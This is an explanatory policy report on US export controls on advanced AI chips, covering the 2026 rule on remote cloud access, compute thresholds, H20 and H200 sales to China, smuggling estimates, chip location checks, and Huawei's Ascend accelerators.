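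The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean start-up with local owners rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for the Shanghai company, the data centre is providing the computing power "for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that this includes customers that provide models to such companies. Read literally, that could affect a developer that runs its model in Malaysia and sells access to Chinese businesses, even if none of them rents a chip.

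### Checking the customers' customers

Suppliers must check both their customers and their customers' customers. A company that sells servers to the Malaysian data centre has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or doesn't know, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" in the EAR already includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

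The seller must also tell the buyer that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). Ordinary customers will notice some of these requirements. If the insurer rented sixteen H200s in Singapore to run Kimi K3, it would be far below the limit, but the data centre would still have reason to ask who owned the insurer.

These questions have the same weakness as Anthropic's ownership checks, because a shell company can hide the real owner. The supplier then relies on an answer the data centre got from its customer.

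### The deadline, the exemption and the five countries

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on how fast BIS processes applications. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition these licences would lift or exactly what "significant" means, though the 12 million threshold seems to be the intended measure. Because the threat concerns future deliveries, an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has much more to lose than one that already has all the chips it needs.

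BIS exempted computing for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The operator or supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to rank its goods, but not to write descriptions of them. BIS said such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. However, the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the operator knows what the customer runs.

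A separate provision, the one aimed most directly at smuggling, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities.

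### What 12 million TPP allows

Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length of each number in bits. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the factor of 2 already included, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it is about twice as fast, but b is half as large, so the TPP is about the same.

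Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. National Law Review calculated the limit for several products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in most countries buy each year without a licence.

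How much it restricts a renter depends on the task. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed. In 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, 760 H100s would perform

760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A Chinese company that stayed within the limit would need more than two years to match GPT-4's training. Repeating Moonshot's training of K3 would also take about two years, assuming Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens.

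More efficient models need much less computation. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights per token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 760 H100s about four months. Someone could therefore still train a good model from scratch within the limit, although training the largest models would take too long.

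The rule restricts adaptation even less. Fine-tuning all of K3's weights takes the memory of about 318 H200s, and a renter may use 757. TPP doesn't measure memory, so a renter may use as many H200s as H100s, even though each H200 has much more memory. The Claude answers that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting came to about 32 billion tokens by the earlier estimate. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H200s could train a model of K3's size on all of those tokens in under a day, and at 10% in about three days.

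BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, but the threshold leaves plenty of room to run them. At 16 chips per copy, 757 H200s could run 47 copies of K3. If the chips achieved 10% of their peak speed while generating answers, they could produce about 360,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 7,000 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. That would be enough for an intelligence service or a group of hackers, though far too little for a popular Chinese chatbot.

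### What the owner of the computers can see and stop

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) argues that these records are enough to find the customers who matter most, since advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power. It also points out that such checks don't require the company to read any data it wouldn't otherwise collect.

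The cloud company usually can't see what the customer is computing. If the Shanghai company rents whole machines and installs its own software, the cloud company can still measure how hard the chips work and how much data moves between them. Hundreds of chips that work at a constant rate for weeks are probably training a model, whereas chips that process users' requests are busier by day than by night. But the cloud company can't tell from these patterns whether the model is for translating manuals or planning cyberattacks, or who will receive the weights. It may not even be able to tell for certain whether the model is a recommender system or a language model.

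Rented access is still easier to control than a sold chip. The owner can disable the Shanghai company's login at any moment, reduce the number of chips it may use, or demand new proof of identity. Once a sold chip has shipped, neither Nvidia nor the US government can switch it off, and the buyer can pass it on. Controls built into the chips, which engineers are researching, could change this. But ending a rental doesn't undo the work already done, and a customer that has downloaded its trained weights keeps them.

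Heim and Egan therefore advised against a general ban. They feared it would take business from American cloud companies, push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to make its own chips. Instead, they wanted cloud companies to verify every customer above a high threshold of computing power and refuse those on the US government's list of restricted entities. The government could extend the refusals quickly if it discovered a new danger.

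The US government had already planned part of this. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about ten and a half years' work for 760 H100s. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

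Under the proposal, the government would have received information about customers, including customers of data centres in the United States. The new rule covers only foreign data centres, which must answer to the companies that sell them chips. Those companies have a commercial interest in believing what the data centres tell them, but the presumption of knowledge makes it risky to do so carelessly.

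### Whether renting was illegal all along

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It bases this on section 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a covered country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says the requirement "has never been limited" to buyers and recipients of chips. BIS says it also applies if a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

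In this reading, the 2023 test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, and the 2026 limit depends on the amount of computing power. A rental can fail either test without failing the other:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by one Chinese company | Over half of the total? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 500 | 300 | Yes | No |
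| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier rentals "contestable", and the history supports this. When the requirement appeared, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained similar wording in a related provision as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS asked for public comments on the same package of rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). In reply to a question from BIS about access through cloud companies, Heim and Egan stated that the controls did not prohibit such access. BIS would have had less reason to ask if it thought it had already dealt with the matter.

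BIS has a reasonable reply for extreme cases. If a Chinese company chooses the chips, pays for them in advance and is the data centre's only customer, the formal owner looks like a front, and it is natural to say the chips were bought "for" the Chinese company. The question about cloud access could have been about everyone else. But an operator with one Chinese customer using 51% of its capacity could hardly have known in 2024 that it had crossed a threshold, since BIS had not mentioned 50%.

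### Authority without an act of Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, argued that the existing "physical export controls" did not cover access through the cloud. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. The Senate has not passed the bill, and if it is not law when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

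The objection is that BIS has now taken by regulation a power that it had asked Congress to grant. BIS can reply that the rule controls hardware, as export law always has, and only adds a prohibited use. That reply is convincing for a new shipment, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is less convincing for a Malaysian company that has owned its chips for two years and now signs a contract with a customer in Shanghai, because the company supplies only computing, which BIS used to call a service outside the EAR.

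A court may never settle this, because the operators with the most reason to sue are foreign companies that need American chips and licences, and they may not want a dispute with the agency that controls their access to both. BIS also gave itself the power to impose the requirement on particular companies by sending an "is informed" letter, the instrument it used against Anthropic in June.

### Splitting orders and the burden on host countries

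A Chinese company can also divide its order between unrelated data centres. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators, it would have 7,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. If the company connects the sites itself, BIS could argue that they are linked, but an operator may not know that the company is renting from the other nine.

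Splitting is a poor way to train one large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each produces 200 gigabytes of updates at every step. Sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, and the chips would have to do this many thousands of times. Engineers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often, though this lowers quality somewhat. Splitting works well for tasks that don't need this exchange, such as answering users, generating training data or running many small experiments.

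Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies report customers who come close to the limit. A cryptographic technique could then reveal whether the same customer was using large amounts of computing power elsewhere, without disclosing the rest of each company's customer list. Under the new rule, a chip supplier might notice a customer appearing in the records of several data centres, but only if it supplied all of them and the customer used the same name at each.

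The rule also disadvantages countries that host data centres. A Malaysian company that wants chips for local hospitals now needs a US licence, but a nearby American competitor can buy the same chips if the supplier files monthly reports. Existing customers might move to the American company because it can expand faster. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

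Governments have some influence over the licence reviews, because BIS considers how well a country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two can reveal discrepancies, such as a data centre that reports 10,000 chips but draws only enough electricity for 2,000.

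China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had not retaliated by late November, when it extended a pause on its restrictions on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States.

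The rule took effect as an interim final rule, so BIS enforces it while accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight and Jones Day reported no amendments in their summaries of 1 December. BIS had also not said publicly how readily it would grant licences, and the Shanghai company's prospects depend largely on that. If BIS refuses a licence, the company can rent fewer chips, spread its work over several operators, look for a provider in the United States or try to buy its own chips.

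## Chips sold to China: the H20 and the H200

A Shanghai company that can't rent enough computing power abroad can try to buy its own chips. Since October 2022, the US government has limited which chips Nvidia may sell to it, and the Chinese government limits which chips the company may import. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

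### How a chip control is built

US chip controls cover chips that exceed a performance limit. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

In October 2022, BIS required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia cut its connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing performance the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It slowed the H100's connection in the same way and called that version the H800. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

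BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, as Mondaq explains. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The new test stops manufacturers from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones to stay below the TPP limit.

| Rule | Data centre chips that need a licence |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more and a connection of 600 GB/s or more |
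| October 2023, upper band | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, lower band | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

An exporter could send a chip in the lower band to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and BIS didn't object. BIS also extended the requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them.

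### A chip designed for the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both bands. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. The rules did not limit memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

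Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. It matters for inference because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new token. With a single user, the highest possible speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 could generate up to 48 tokens a second, an H20 up to 57, and an H200 up to 69. Each token takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, and the H20 could do the arithmetic for 2,100 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle most of the time, and making them faster would hardly help.

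This changes when the chip serves many users at once, as on a busy Kimi K3 host, because they share each reading of the weights. By the same calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users. As more users are added, the H100 overtakes it and eventually becomes nearly seven times as fast. The H100 has a similar advantage in training and in reading long prompts, where the chip processes many tokens together. The October 2023 limits therefore slowed training much more than inference.

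Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that memory can limit a fast chip's performance. They still prefer to set legal thresholds in arithmetic operations, because memory measures are complex and vary too much to give a clear trigger. The drawback of this simpler approach is that it can miss chips like the H20, which has limited arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth.

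### The H20's licence and its reversal

About a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, whose combined arithmetic speed equaled that of about 220,000 H100s.

That month, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or connection bandwidth. The 2023 limits had not covered either kind of bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

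The government reversed itself in July 2025. In August, it demanded 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

Nvidia soon had little H20 revenue to share. China's internet regulator had summoned the company at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and restricted imports. The United States had changed its policy on the chip twice in four months, and by the time it allowed sales again, the Chinese government no longer wanted them.

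### H200 sales with conditions

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so the decision went far beyond restoring sales of the H20. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

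Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions on H200 sales to China. The sales could not take production capacity from American customers or exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The government also replaced the revenue share with a 25% tariff. An H200 made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going to China so that the government could collect the tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Taxing the import presumably avoided the constitutional problem with taxing the export.

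The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Few chips were delivered at first. In July, an official described H200 exports as "minimal". The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia said in August its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was close to zero.

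Beijing was rationing the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use them for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference. This division suits the hardware, since fast arithmetic matters most in training. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

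Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with these sales of $2.4 billion. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100 in early 2025, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

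Chinese companies are also buying chips that need no special permission. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards for over $35 billion. As it did with the H20, Nvidia is selling China a weaker product that complies with the US limits.

### How many chips are smuggled

A company that can't buy these chips legally can buy them on China's grey market, where reselling them is not a crime under Chinese law. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) there at the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Two of these servers, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost about $1.8 million. Servers with Blackwell chips, the newer generation that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan each.

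Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. Three research groups have estimated the number with statistical models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two methods. The last two estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit in which a faster chip counts as several H100s.

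| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If A is that number, r the share that really reached China and d the share of smuggling that anyone has detected, then

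total = A × r / d.

Epoch assumed that the detection rate, d, was probably about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half the alleged chips arrived, a detection rate of 25% gives an estimate of 564,000, while 10% gives 1.4 million and 80% gives 176,000. The estimate depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected, and there is little evidence about that.

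The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, based on reporters' counts, and 204 to 12,000 chips each. It then added an allowance for chips not sold through such sellers. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

The overlap between these estimates is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch took much of its second method from CNAS. An error in the CNAS model would affect all three. Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $25,000 a chip, the difference could pay for up to 128,000 H100s, although some of the servers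 may not have contained AI chips.

Epoch's middle estimate of the diversion would be about a third of all China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia calls the diversion that authorities and the media have found "insignificant" compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to defend even if undetected diversion is left out, because the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself. Nvidia could reasonably reply that courts have not yet confirmed most of these cases.

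US policy also affects how much smuggling occurs. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch, found that over $1 billion in chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 needed a licence. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the government reversed the requirement.

### The main cases

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million arrived there within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the whole scheme but assumes that between half and all of them reached China.

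The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia accounted for only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The remaining chips, about 50,000, may have gone to China, but the gap between the two counts doesn't prove it. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the US authorities.

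Smaller cases have gone further in court. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty over a scheme that sent about 1,800 H100s to China. Prosecutors also brought cases over 400 A100s that went through a Florida company and about 1,600 H100s linked to a California company.

Investigators have a hard job because most American-designed chips are made abroad and change hands several times. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (quoted in Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Someone could divert it at each sale. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky (quoted in Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export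 Control*, 2025). These devices can show where a shipment went until someone finds them.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also report its own location. The most promising method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

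d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in China, because even the island province of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make a signal travel faster. The test would fail if someone extracted the key and let another machine answer. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off.

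*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. CSET compared five approaches, including GPS, video inspections and stock records, and concluded that only in-person visits and the signal test were currently good enough. In its simulations, the signal test was more cost-effective than visits, though CSET also found serious limitations.

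Nvidia already has some of this technology. In December 2025, it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software and let BIS audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The announcement did not mention other kinds of buyers. Nobody has shown publicly how well such a system works against smugglers trying to defeat it.

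The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Sellers would also have to report suspected diversion. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

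The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says the reaction from Nvidia's staff in private was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account, but the company's November announcement makes the feasibility objection hard to maintain.

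Other critics doubt that location is the right thing to check, because it doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to combine location checks with controls on rented computing power, but the checks can still help against smuggling.

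Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act is too weak. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between several kinds of check, including "periodic" inspections that need not be unannounced. Rehman notes having no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection has time to prepare for it.

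### Chips that need permission to run

If a location check shows that a chip has reached China, nobody can switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before going online.

One design gives each chip an allowance of operations. When the chip has used them up, it stops until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. An allowance of 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about a month at 40% of its peak speed. Each licence is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, so the owner can't reuse an old licence or copy another chip's.

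*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three ways to build this. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The cheapest would adapt counters that the H100 already has, but engineers designed those to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's basic software could probably interfere with them.

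None of these designs has a working prototype that can withstand tampering by a determined owner. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chips without the feature, including all the H20s and H200s already in China, would keep working. Ansari thinks a government with a good laboratory could probably defeat any protection, so designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering.

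Nvidia strongly objects to remote shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. The danger is real, because anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw could threaten hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, raises the same concern about trust over the milder Chip Security Act. A foreign government that saw Commerce shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have reason to worry about chips that needed American permission to run.

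### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of its computing power and left little for research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker model or to influence policy, but the grey-market prices support their claims.

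Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. Some smuggled chips may be missing from the estimate. The controls can't explain the whole difference, because American companies also spend more.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls harm the United States because they leave the Chinese market to local competitors. The H200 tested this argument, since Washington allowed the sales and Beijing limited them anyway. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, had already concluded in February that the sales would temporarily ease Chinese companies' shortage but did not appear to change China's effort to replace American chips. However, the test came after three years of bans and reversals had given Beijing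 good reason not to depend on Nvidia, and earlier, steadier sales might have had a different effect.

Chatham House makes a different argument against relying on chip controls: developers can compensate for missing hardware with more efficient methods. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors. Kimi K3 and the short lag between open and closed models also seem to support this argument.

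But if these models were trained on advanced American chips, they aren't evidence that Chinese developers can do without them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally under the 2022 limits. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the developers may have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, but it's impossible to tell which from the weights. The models' success would then show that developers got around the controls, which is as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to drop them.

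## Chips made in China: Huawei's Ascend

If the Shanghai company can't get Nvidia's chips, it can buy Ascend accelerators from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, but that their combined computing power will be less than 4% of that of the chips Nvidia produces that year.

### What goes into an accelerator

Huawei's engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised design software. A foundry, a factory that makes other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers with lithography machines and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. The dies do the arithmetic. They need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the dies so that data can move quickly through thousands of tiny wires. A packaging plant mounts the dies and the memory together. Developers then need software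 that turns their programs into instructions for the chip.

| Input | Main suppliers | China's own suppliers | Restrictions on Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Smaller firms | US licence needed |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | No access to TSMC's advanced processes |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No equivalent of ASML's best machines | No sales of the best machines to China |
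| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC | No sales of HBM to China |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | No access to TSMC's lines; many tools unrestricted |
| Developers' software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | CUDA is built for Nvidia's chips |

ASML's best machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use older machines that print with 193-nanometre light. It can still print very fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

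### The current Ascends

Many Ascend chips have been designed in China but built with parts made elsewhere. The 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. In 2024, Huawei got around US controls by buying TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on China's SMIC.

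| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | About 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Estimated output in 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 | – |

The speeds compare the chips on 8-bit arithmetic, except for the 910C, which Epoch AI rates on 16-bit arithmetic because it has no comparable 8-bit mode. Multiplying each speed by the number of chips gives a total of about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

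The two versions of the 950 have the same dies but different memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts, where memory bandwidth matters less, and Epoch AI thinks it uses a cheaper kind of memory than HBM. The 950DT, intended for generating answers, matches the H20's bandwidth and has over three times its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic and has twice the bandwidth.

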